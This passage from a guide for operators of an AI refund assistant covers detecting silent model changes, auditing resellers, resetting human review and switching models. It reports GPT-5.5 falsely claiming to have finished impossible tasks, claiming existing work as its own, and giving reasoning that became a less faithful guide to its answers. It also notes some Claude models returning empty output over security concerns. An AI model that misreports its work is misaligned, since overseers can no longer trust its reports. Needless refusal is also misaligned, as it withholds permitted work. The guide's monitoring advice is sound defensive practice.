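This probe works well because the model was likely to give either of two codes, so even a small change to the model could make one of them more likely. The shop should also include some clear complaints, whose codes are less likely to change but would reveal the most serious failures if they did.

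At 7 cents per complaint, a baseline of 50 runs for each of five probes would cost $17.50. Running each probe three times a day would cost about $383 a year.

A fault that affects few requests is harder to catch. If 16% of requests reach a faulty server, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 20 probe runs will reach it. If only 1% do, the chance is 18%. Even when a probe run reaches the faulty server, one odd reply among 20 may not be enough for the test to detect the fault.

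### Comparing whole replies

Reason codes are easy to count, but apologies vary from run to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted a two-sample test to free text. They compared replies to the same prompt position by position and counted how many tokens matched. The test then combines three averages:

difference = matches within the baseline + matches within the new replies − 2 × matches between the two groups

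If two baseline replies share 12 tokens on average, two new replies also share 12, and a baseline reply and a new one share 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. Shuffling the replies between the groups shows how large a difference chance can produce.

Gao and colleagues tried this on open models they had deliberately altered, for example by quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected the alterations in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but it caught some swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

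"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports tests of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of the model Meta had published, and some of the 11 differed more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1.

A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found the test less dependable. The test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model, because companies run them with different software. A positive result therefore shows that the replies differ, but not that anyone has swapped the model.

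### Cheaper tests that use a single token

Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some vendors return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which give much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers averaged each token's log probability over several requests and used a permutation test to check whether the averages had changed.

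Only 23% of the services reached through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between the two. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

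To find border inputs, the method sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It stores 50 replies to each of five such prompts, then collects three new replies to each prompt at every check.

Both studies tested their methods on open models with small, deliberate changes, some as slight as one extra training step. The table shows how often each test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would get 50%. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

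| Study | Method | Changed model scored higher | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| 2025 | 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| 2025 | Comparison of whole replies | 67.0% | $146 |
| 2026 | Border inputs | 90% | $2.20 |
| 2026 | Comparison of whole replies at temperature zero | 88% | $67 |

The two studies used different sets of models and changes, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

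In the 2025 study, the researchers also monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Only three involved closed models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 services. These numbers are uncertain because the researchers could not confirm the changes. Two hosting companies declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

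The 2026 study found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

The shop may not be able to use either method. Recent Claude models do not let operators set the temperature to zero, which the border-input method needs. These tests also don't measure how the model handles refunds. The shop can best use a single-token test as a cheap way to decide when to rerun its own complaints.

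### Auditing a reseller

Some operators buy access through a reseller, which could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. An audit has to distinguish such a substitution from harmless differences, such as the reseller's own standing instructions or a different temperature setting.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure factual questions with numerical answers. Near the limit of its knowledge, a model often repeats the same specific answer, right or wrong, while other models answer differently. The auditor first collects the model's answers from the vendor's official API, then counts how often a reseller's answers disagree. GPT-5.4 disagreed with its own earlier answers on 1.6% of 317 questions. Under the paper's rule, about 20 disagreements, or 6%, would be enough to flag a reseller.

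The method detected all 155 substitutions that could have benefited a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting question preparation.

Fang and colleagues also varied the standing instructions, the temperature and the background documents supplied to the model. Their method still made no mistakes, but the whole-reply comparison wrongly flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 checks. Independent tests would be valuable, because the team was comparing its own method with others. Still, the result suggests that the shop should keep its settings fixed when it uses a whole-reply comparison.

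In a field test of six resale platforms, 7 of 28 services gave answers inconsistent with the official model, and six of the seven were sold as Claude. Fang and colleagues do not accuse the resellers of fraud, because the test cannot identify the cause.

A reseller that diverts only a tenth of requests to another model is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case for open models, which the auditor can run independently. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the genuine model had written it. Harmless settings shift the scores of all the replies together, so the test corrects for that shift. A substitute model adds a few replies that remain very surprising after the correction.

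With 200 requests and less than $0.16 in API charges, *API-TAIL* detected providers diverting 10% of requests to a substitute model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the diversion. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another method, which flagged a change in 78% of tests where the model was different and in only 8% where the temperature had changed slightly. Even 8% is too high to justify accusing a provider after one audit.

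### False alarms from daily tests

If the shop runs one test a day at the 5% level, it will get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changes (365 × 0.05). Staff who investigate these and find nothing may well ignore later alarms. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the rule the shop chooses.

| Rule | Expected false alarms per year |
|---|---|
| Five probes, each tested separately at 5% | 91 |
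| One combined test at 5% | 18 |
| One combined test at 1% | 3.7 |
| One combined test at 5%, confirmed by a second test at 5% | 0.9 |
| One combined test at 0.1% | 0.4 |

The confirmation rule makes detection less likely on any one day. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a given change, both will detect it 64% of the time. But if the change lasts, the shop gets another chance every day, and the probability of catching it within three days is about 95%.

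These figures assume that the results are independent, which they won't be if every test uses the same small baseline. If that baseline happens to contain unusual replies, the test could raise a false alarm day after day, and the second test would wrongly confirm it. A larger baseline reduces this risk. If the shop has no other reason to suspect a change, it can also replay the probes on another day to check whether the old baseline was typical.

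Researchers who monitor live services use much stricter rules. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues required a score at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, as well as a minimum size. For border inputs, they counted a change only if the replies had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. The shop could not wait that long if customers were receiving wrong refunds, so it should also set hard limits that need no statistics, such as an immediate alert for any refund above the price of the goods.

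Some alarms will be correct but unimportant. A new type of chip can shift the probabilities slightly without affecting any refund. The shop should respond to a confirmed alarm by running its full set of complaints, and switch models or change the prompt only if those results are worse.

### When users report a decline

People often say that a model has got worse when tests find little or no change. After complaints about GPT-5.5 in May 2026, Stet's *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) repeated 21 programming tasks that it had attempted 13 days earlier. The model completed 18, down from 19. Reviewers' average scores rose slightly, and the cost per task hardly changed.

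Stet concluded that performance had not broadly collapsed, though it saw signs of weakness on a few difficult tasks. The test was too small to rule out a moderate decline. A drop in the true success rate from 90% to 80% would have lowered the expected number of successes from about 19 to about 17, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

Chishti and colleagues had a similar difficulty when a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed all their tests one day and failed a security-related test the next. They suspected a silent change in Anthropic's systems, but had too few runs to rule out ordinary variation. They point out that operators usually cannot tell whether a new model, a stricter safety rule, different serving software or chance caused a difference.

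Complaints can be right even when the vendor's tests find nothing, as happened at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. If the shop's staff say the assistant has become careless, the shop should save the conversations they mean, with the time, platform and returned model name, and run its probes that day instead of waiting for the next scheduled test. If the probes show no change, it can replay the saved conversations several times to see whether the mistakes recur. It should also check whether its own prompt, product range or mix of customer complaints has changed, because any of these can make the same model give worse answers.

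## Resetting human trust and automated checks after a change

When the refund assistant gets a new model, the shop's staff still check its work based on what they learned about the old one. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but make them in replies that the staff don't check. Automated checks can also go out of date, because the shop tuned them to the old model's output.

### How a better model can let more mistakes through

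Suppose the old model handles 900 of 1,000 complaints correctly, and staff know its weaknesses well enough to check and correct exactly the 100 it gets wrong, so no mistake reaches a customer. The new model gets 930 right but fails on 45 of the 900 that the old model handled correctly. If staff keep checking the same 100 complaints, those 45 mistakes reach customers.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
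| Mistakes among the 100 complaints staff check | 100 | 25 |
| Mistakes among the 900 they do not check | 0 | 45 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 70 |

The total falls by 30, but the number of mistakes that reach customers rises from 0 to 45.

The review records would not show the problem. Before the change, every reply that staff checked was wrong, and now only one in four is, so a manager could easily conclude that the assistant needs less review. If staff also read one in fifty of the other 900 replies, they would read 18 and have about a 40% chance of finding no mistakes.

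The shop loses the most when its staff know the old model well. If they had picked 100 complaints at random to review, they would have missed 90 of the old model's mistakes and about 63 of the new one's, so the upgrade would have helped. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, because they know which kinds of complaint the model gets wrong but not which individual ones.

The old review rule still has some value. Staff find a mistake in one in four replies they check under that rule, compared with one in twenty other replies. They should keep using it at first and add checks elsewhere.

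### A score for compatibility with what people have learned

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem in systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. They measure an update with a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

In the example above, the score is 855 ÷ 900, or 95%. An update that introduces no new mistakes scores 100%, no matter how few old mistakes it fixes.

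The score treats all new mistakes alike, but some matter more to the people checking. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter paper by the same team, therefore also defines compatibility for a particular user. An update is "locally compatible" if the new model is right in every case where the old model was right and the user trusted it. If the new model fails on a lost-parcel claim, the update can still be locally compatible because staff will read the reply anyway, but not if it fails on a broken-kettle claim that the old model got right and staff trusted it to handle.

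To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Workers could accept its label or ask for the correct answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for asking. The true labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to do the task without help, but they could learn when Marvin failed, for example on every blue square.

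Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which added no new kinds of mistake, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects it had labelled correctly before. The compatible update raised workers' scores. Workers given the incompatible update scored lower than those whose adviser had not improved, and their results stabilised again only after they had learned the new pattern.

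The payments help explain the size of the effect. A worker who always knew when to trust Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. The upgrade could therefore add at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, less than the cost of accepting one wrong label. The researchers chose a high penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions, and an incompatible update would do less harm where mistakes are less serious. The workers also saw the result of each decision immediately, whereas a member of the shop's staff who approves a wrong refund may never find out.

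Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved in all six comparisons, but compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. Most updates change the training data much less, so these scores are probably not typical.

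Their remedy adds a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + weight × loss on cases the old model got right

With a moderate weight, they improved compatibility without losing much accuracy, but higher weights reduced accuracy more. The shop can't apply this method to a model that its vendor trains, but it can calculate the compatibility score from its own test complaints, both overall and for the kinds that staff don't usually read.

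### How people judge an updated system

People may not notice that an update has made a system worse, even when they can compare the versions. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, most participants watched the old and updated agents side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that updates could do harm.

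Some participants saw both agents on the board they had just corrected. When the update had made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, they chose the better agent only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Others saw the agents on a board where the agents' scores differed most, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so the shop can't judge a briefing by whether staff liked it.

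These participants had supplied the corrections themselves, which may have made them more inclined to believe the update had worked. The shop's staff supplied no corrections to the new model, although they may have read the vendor's launch announcement.

Experiments with language models suggest that reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions and could then discuss five of their answers with an adviser, usually a language model. Some models consistently argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one.

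When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful models 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful models persuaded participants 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38%. Trust generally started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so a new model with a warmer tone might win more trust from staff without being more accurate.

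The questions were hard, and students choosing between two options in a preliminary test got only 47% right. The shop's staff can look up the order and the refund policy, so they should be harder to mislead.

None of these studies replaced a language model that people had learned to supervise. Bansal and colleagues changed a simulated adviser, and Solomon and colleagues changed a game-playing agent. Jones and colleagues used language models but did not test a change of version. The claim that reviewers will trust an upgraded language model in the wrong places is therefore an inference, though the results on simpler systems make it plausible.

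Language models also fail in less regular ways than Marvin did. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) points out that if errors fall into many small groups, people can't remember them all. Staff may then know less about the old model than they think, and so lose less useful knowledge when the operator replaces it.

### When the model reports work it has not done

The shop's staff may also rely on the model's account of its work. If the old model's "refund issued" messages were almost always true, staff may have stopped checking the payment log.

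OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes a result that supports resetting trust after a model change. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave a version representative of the final model an impossible programming task. The model falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception in Apollo's other tests of covert actions.

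When OpenAI had both models continue its employees' coding sessions, GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than the other model did. Nearly all the misbehaviour in that test was low in severity.

Apollo's percentages apply only to impossible tasks, so the effect on the shop depends on how often it gets them. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refunds can't go through because the customer's card has closed. At Apollo's rates, false reports would rise from about 1.4 to 5.8 per thousand. Apollo tested programming, not refunds, so the shop can't assume these rates apply. It can measure its own rates by adding closed cards and missing orders to its tests and counting each model's false reports. Its code should also compare every "refund issued" message with the payment record.

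### When the reasoning text goes blank

Some operators read a model's reasoning, or have software search it, for signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a change that can disable this check. With thinking on, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier Claude models return a readable summary of their reasoning by default. Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field unless the operator requests the summary. In its *migration guide* for Opus 5, Anthropic calls this "a silent change from Claude Opus 4.6".

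Suppose the shop used Opus 4.6 with thinking on, and its software passed a complaint to staff whenever the summary contained a phrase such as "the policy is unclear". After a move to Opus 5, the software would be searching empty text, so the alerts would stop even when the new model was unsure.

The shop can restore the summaries with one setting. It should also add an alert for empty reasoning text, but not for replies with no thinking block, because the model sometimes skips thinking on simple requests. It then needs to test the phrase search again, because a separate model writes the summaries and the older models gave more detail in the first few lines. Anthropic doesn't return the full reasoning at any setting.

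Opus 5.5, like Sonnet 5.5, also hides the notes between tool calls by default, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A beta setting returns the notes but not the reasoning. An operator that uses it will see activity on its screens, but its phrase search will still find nothing.

Even visible reasoning can become less informative after a model change. OpenAI tests whether a second model can identify what influenced an answer by reading the reasoning. GPT-5.5 did about as well as other GPT-5 models overall but worse on two sets of health questions. On one set, it had become more likely to choose the patient's own diagnosis, though its reasoning expressed caution about that diagnosis and did not cite it as evidence. OpenAI concluded that the reasoning had become a less faithful guide to the answer.

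A customer's insistence might similarly affect the refund assistant's decision without appearing in its reasoning. The shop can test for this by running the same complaint with and without the insistent sentence and comparing the refunds. Anthropic's pages and OpenAI's tests show how these checks can weaken, but they do not measure any resulting harm to operators.

### When the grader is also a model

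Operators often use a second model to grade the first one's replies, for example to judge whether an apology is polite and accurate. Vendors retire grading models too, and operators may be tempted to keep the grading prompt and change only the model's name.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested this practice on 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Each model graded how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with people's. They used two fixed prompts. One asked for a grade directly. The other asked the model to rate the passage against a list of questions, and the ratings were then converted into a grade.

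The table shows how often the grades exactly matched human grades on test sets from 2019 and 2020, along with the regression rates Yu and colleagues report.

| Upgrade | Prompt | Match, 2019 set | Match, 2020 set | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | Direct | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | Question list | 39.0% → 45.1% | 50.4% → 51.4% | 11.5% |
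| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | Direct | 42.7% → 47.6% | 44.2% → 53.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | Question list | 44.8% → 52.2% | 52.9% → 54.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | Direct | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% |

The 28.0% fits Yu and colleagues' other figures only as a share of all judgements, although they describe it as a share of the old model's correct ones. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time, and losing 28% of those judgements would lower the match rate by only 16 points, but it fell by more than 20. GPT-5 Mini therefore lost about half of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgements, which gives a compatibility score of roughly 50%.

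The same upgrade made the grader much worse with one prompt and slightly better with the other. Neither prompt was always safer, because the question list produced more regressions than the direct prompt when Gemini changed. The shop therefore has to test its own grading prompt with the new model.

The explanations that come with the grades are not a reliable safeguard either. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the reasons for regressions among the Gemini Flash models. With the question list, it judged that the new model had reasoned soundly but given a contradictory grade in 18.3% of cases. The researchers checked only 50 classifications by hand, so the percentage is approximate.

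The study measured disagreement with people about search results and did not track the effects on businesses that relied on such grades. The researchers repeated only the Gemini runs and reported only that the averages were stable, so some of the smallest regression rates may be partly noise.

A changed grader can make an unchanged assistant look worse. Suppose 90% of the shop's apologies are acceptable. The old grader passes 98% of the acceptable ones and 10% of the others, so the overall pass rate is:

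0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 89.2%

A stricter grader that passes only 90% of the acceptable apologies, and still passes 10% of the others, gives a score of 82.0%. That is about seven points lower, although the apologies are the same. If the shop replaced the assistant's model on the same day, it would probably blame the assistant for the drop.

To avoid this, the shop should change one model at a time and run the old and new graders on the same stored replies. It should also compare the new grader's marks with people's, as Yu and colleagues recommend after every change of model. Staff could label 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable replies without seeing either grader's marks, then count how many good replies the new grader rejects and how many bad ones it passes. Two people should label some of the same replies, because staff can't expect the grader to agree with them more often than they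 agree with each other.

### Restarting human review

After a change of model, the shop should treat its review rules as unproven and let staff relax them only as evidence comes in.

1. Before the switch, list every check that depends on the old model's habits, including review rules, phrase searches, alerts and graders.
2. For each kind of complaint, decide what error rate is acceptable without routine review.
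3. From the first day, have staff check every reply, or as large a share as they can manage. If they can't check them all, choose replies at random within each kind, including the kinds they used to trust.
4. Reduce review for one kind at a time, once staff have checked enough replies.
5. Write new review rules around the mistakes they find, and keep a small random sample of everything else.

The shop can set the number of checks as it did for late deliveries. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no mistakes in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the shop can choose n so that this chance is below 5%. The table also gives the number of checks required if staff find one mistake.

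| Highest acceptable error rate | Checks needed with no mistakes | Checks needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

For a limit of 2%, staff who read every reply could finish after 149 complaints of one kind, but at the old rate of one in fifty they would have to wait for 7,450. In the example at the start of this section, 5% of the replies that staff used to trust were wrong, so staff would find about seven mistakes in 149 random checks of those replies.

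The shop should choose the number of checks and the permitted number of mistakes before it starts. If staff restart the count after each mistake, they will eventually get a run of 59 correct replies by luck, even from a model that is wrong more than 5% of the time.

These numbers assume that staff notice every mistake. The shop can test this by adding 20 replies with known mistakes to the review queue and making sure they can't be sent to customers. If staff catch 16, they are finding about 80% of mistakes, so a sample in which they find 8 real mistakes probably contains about 10. Staff should see the correct answers soon after the test, along with the outcomes of real refunds that customers dispute. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned which models to trust only when they had that kind of feedback.

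For some complaints, staff should also enter the correct refund before they see the model's, and software should compare the two. The software should keep the original entry even if staff later change their minds, because participants in those experiments answered every question before discussing it, and the models still persuaded many of them to abandon correct answers.

### Briefing the reviewers

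Staff need to know how the new model differs from the old one, and the launch announcement's list of strengths will not show this. Following Solomon and colleagues, the shop can show staff the pairs of test replies in which the two models differed most. For example, staff might see the old model refund one broken cup and the new one refund the whole order.

Such pairs make the differences look more common than they are, so each should come with a count, such as "15 of 200 orders with several items". Without the count, staff might start to distrust everything the model does. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 31% of participants said they had lost significant trust after language models gave them false information, 20% reported a minor loss and 49% none. One participant wrote that seeing the survey's example of a false answer made them feel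 insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. Participants were describing their own trust, which may not match how closely they check answers.

The shop should test the briefing on replies that staff have not seen. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* explains why the choice of measure matters. Someone may correctly suspect an answer but be unable to work out the right one, so their final accuracy will not improve. In the paper's user study, a different measure showed a benefit from teaching people about a model's errors on a task where accuracy had shown none.

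For the shop, this means scoring separately whether staff pick out the replies that need checking and whether they then correct them. Staff who miss incorrect replies need better examples of the model's mistakes or a new review rule. Those who find the replies but enter the wrong refund need clearer guidance on the refund policy, and more examples will not help.

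## Deciding whether to switch, and what to ask of the vendor

The shop's tests will rarely all favour the same model. In the running example, the new model handles more complaints correctly, but it overpays on some orders and costs 3.75 cents more per complaint. Staff should write rules for how much each result matters before they see the numbers, because afterwards they can justify almost any choice.

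### Written requirements and a gate

Chishti and colleagues propose a three-part procedure. First, the operator writes down what the product must do, with a measurable limit for each requirement. The operator then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and runs each test several times. Finally, a gate compares each group's result with its limit, and any failure blocks the upgrade until someone has reviewed it.

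One example is an assistant that writes database code. More than 95% of its code must pass the functional tests, all of its structured output must have the right format, and none of its code may fail a security test.

The shop's version might look like this:

| Requirement | Test | The gate blocks the switch if |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the price of the damaged goods | 200 orders with several items | Any overpayment gets past the shop's own code |
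| At least 98% of late-delivery complaints end correctly | 149 complaints | Any complaint ends wrongly |
| The shop pays once per damaged item | 200 refunds with a simulated timeout | Any customer would receive two payments |
| The assistant answers harmless questions | 1,140 allowed prompts | The new model refuses significantly more than the old one |
| A complaint costs at most 10 cents | Replay of 1,000 complaints | The average exceeds 10 cents |

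Some of these limits are firmer than others. At 10.75 cents, the new model exceeds the cost limit, but the shop may decide that better answers justify a higher budget. If so, it should record who changed the limit and why. In its guide for coding agents, OpenAI warns against fixing a failed migration by weakening the required format, dropping tools or changing business rules, which people under a deadline may also be tempted to do.

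No test can prove that a model meets a limit of zero, so the shop should also enforce its most important rules in code. A long list of requirements also makes false alarms more likely. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of failing a model that is good enough, the gate will block that model about 40% of the time. The shop can decide in advance to allow one repeat test, on new complaints, after a narrow failure.

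The only evidence for this procedure is the small trial described earlier. Chishti and colleagues sorted their 25 programming prompts into authentication, data validation and structured output. Authentication and database functions mostly stayed stable across the seven Claude models, while structured output changed more. For example, when a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested output, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns.

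The trial used thresholds set by intuition and did not put a live product through the gate. It therefore supports grouping tests by risk but does not show that gates reduce failures for customers.

### Repairing a failed upgrade

The shop can sometimes adopt a model that failed the test by changing the setup around the model. In the earlier example, the new model overpaid on 15 of 1,000 complaints, which cost $900, and saved $300 of staff time elsewhere. It also cost $37.50 more to run. Without such changes, the upgrade would lose the shop $637.50 per thousand complaints.

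Suppose the shop's code now sends every refund for more than one item to staff. They check 30 complaints per thousand, including the 15 overpayments, at $6 each, for a total of $180. The upgrade then saves $82.50 ($300 − $180 − $37.50), so the model is now worth adopting, although it is still not a drop-in replacement.

A gate can delay a switch only until the old model's retirement date. After that, the shop has to choose among the models it can still get, and they might all fail. In that case, it could let the best one answer questions and have staff handle the refunds until the shop finds a fix.

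### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes one such decision in detail. Verint, which sells customer support software, has a system that answers questions from company documents, mainly for call-centre staff. It handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. The system ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement.

Verint started with eleven models that had passed its internal checks on privacy, licensing, cost and other risks. It removed any that could not keep to the required output format, then any that were slower or less accurate than the old model, or that answered "I don't know" too often. It then checked the style of the remaining models' answers and chose a combination that covered every region.

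Accuracy was the hardest part to measure. Verint used a language model as a grader, but such graders make mistakes, so three people first marked a sample of answers by hand. On Verint's own questions, they judged 40 answers right and 14 wrong. The grader passed 37 of the 40 right answers and 5 of the 14 wrong ones.

Some ready-made graders did much worse. One that scored relevance passed right and wrong answers about equally often, so its scores didn't measure accuracy. The human graders disagreed too. One misread a document about benefits and marked a wrong answer as right.

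Verint then used a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption and updates it with evidence:

1. Estimate how often the grader passes right answers (t) and wrong answers (f). Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each count gives t = 38 ÷ 42 = 90.5% and f = 6 ÷ 16 = 37.5%.
2. Run the grader on both models' answers to every test question.
3. Turn each verdict into a probability that the answer is right. This is t ÷ (t + f), or 71%, after a pass and (1 − t) ÷ (2 − t − f), or 13%, after a fail.
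4. Average these probabilities for each model and subtract to get the difference in accuracy.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with other plausible values of t and f. The spread of results shows how uncertain the difference is.

The last step matters because the hand-marked sample had only 14 wrong answers, so f could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

The table shows the estimated gain in accuracy over Claude 3 Haiku for five of the candidates, in percentage points, with 90% intervals in brackets. HotpotQA is a public set of questions that require facts from several texts.

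| Model | Verint's questions | HotpotQA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Not chosen |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Main replacement |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Used where the system must process files |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Rejected |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Rejected |

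Anthropic's newer Haiku had the highest estimated accuracy, but it was in a higher price tier than the old model and was available in only one of the four regions Verint listed. An operator that considered only the vendor's own models would have missed Qwen3-32B, which was cheaper than the old model, was available in all four regions and cut the typical response time from just over a second to about 0.6 seconds.

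The estimated gains are probably too small. Step 3 treats an answer as equally likely to be right or wrong before grading, although people had judged 40 of 54 answers right. This pulls every estimate towards 50%. On Verint's questions, the grader passed 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers, but the method estimated its accuracy at 60.8%. A standard correction, (pass rate − f) ÷ (t − f), gives 84%. For Nova 2 Lite, the method's estimate is 55.9% and the corrected estimate is 68%, so the correction widens the gap between the models from 5 points to 16.

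The method can therefore help the shop decide which model is better, but not whether a model meets a fixed requirement such as 98%. It also assumes the grader is equally accurate on every model's answers. Verint tested only in English and based its choice on two sets of questions.

Verint also applied a stricter rule than the one it had written down. The written rule was to reject models with a measurable fall in accuracy. Gemma showed no such fall, but Verint rejected it because an improvement was not certain. The stricter rule is defensible for a product with large customers, but an operator should choose between the two before the test.

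Verint rewrote a Claude 3 Haiku prompt for Nova 2 Lite, both by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new prompts was clearly better than the original. One tool's prompts raised accuracy on Verint's own questions, partly by making the model decline to answer more often, but the gain did not carry over to HotpotQA. The shop should therefore test its old prompt on the new model before paying for a new prompt.

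### Staying, running both, switching in stages or leaving

An operator that has found a suitable model still has to decide when and how to move.

| Option | Main cost | Effect of the old model's retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the snapshot | The old price, and a migration later | Ends the option |
| Run both models side by side | Two model bills for each complaint | Ends the option |
| Switch in stages | Two sets of prompts and settings to maintain | Removes the way back |
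| Change vendor | New code, contract and tests | Leaves the option open, but without the old model for comparison |

Staying is reasonable if the product works well and the new model offers little. It can also spare the operator a migration, as it did for developers who skipped o4-mini. But an operator who stays may forget the old model's shutdown date. *When the Model Retires* estimates that developers of open-source projects made 82% of their migrations after the old model had shut down. Only 9% of these late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, and 55% within three months.

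A late change does not always mean that customers met a broken product. Reviewers classed 40% of late changes as repairs and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and some of the projects may not have been in use. Experience with an earlier retirement did not seem to help. Among 85 projects that faced at least two retirements, the share that moved late was 73% both times.

The shop should work backwards from the retirement date. If testing takes two weeks, repairs and retests take two more, and a staged switch takes three, it needs 49 days. With 60 days' notice, it has 11 days to spare.

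To run both models side by side, the shop sends each new complaint to both but lets only the old one act. The shop records the new model's refund requests without paying them. This adds $107.50 per thousand complaints to the usual $70, and it tests the new model on current complaints instead of old ones. As with replayed complaints, the comparison becomes less useful once the new model asks a different question from the old one.

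In a staged switch, the new model serves a small share of customers first, so any mistake affects fewer people. The shop should choose these customers at random and keep each conversation on one model. But rare problems take longer to appear when the share is small. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 complaints a week and the new model makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 200. If the new model handles 5% of the complaints, the shop has a 22% chance of seeing the mistake in the first week and needs twelve weeks to reach 95%, compared with three weeks if the new model handles 20%.

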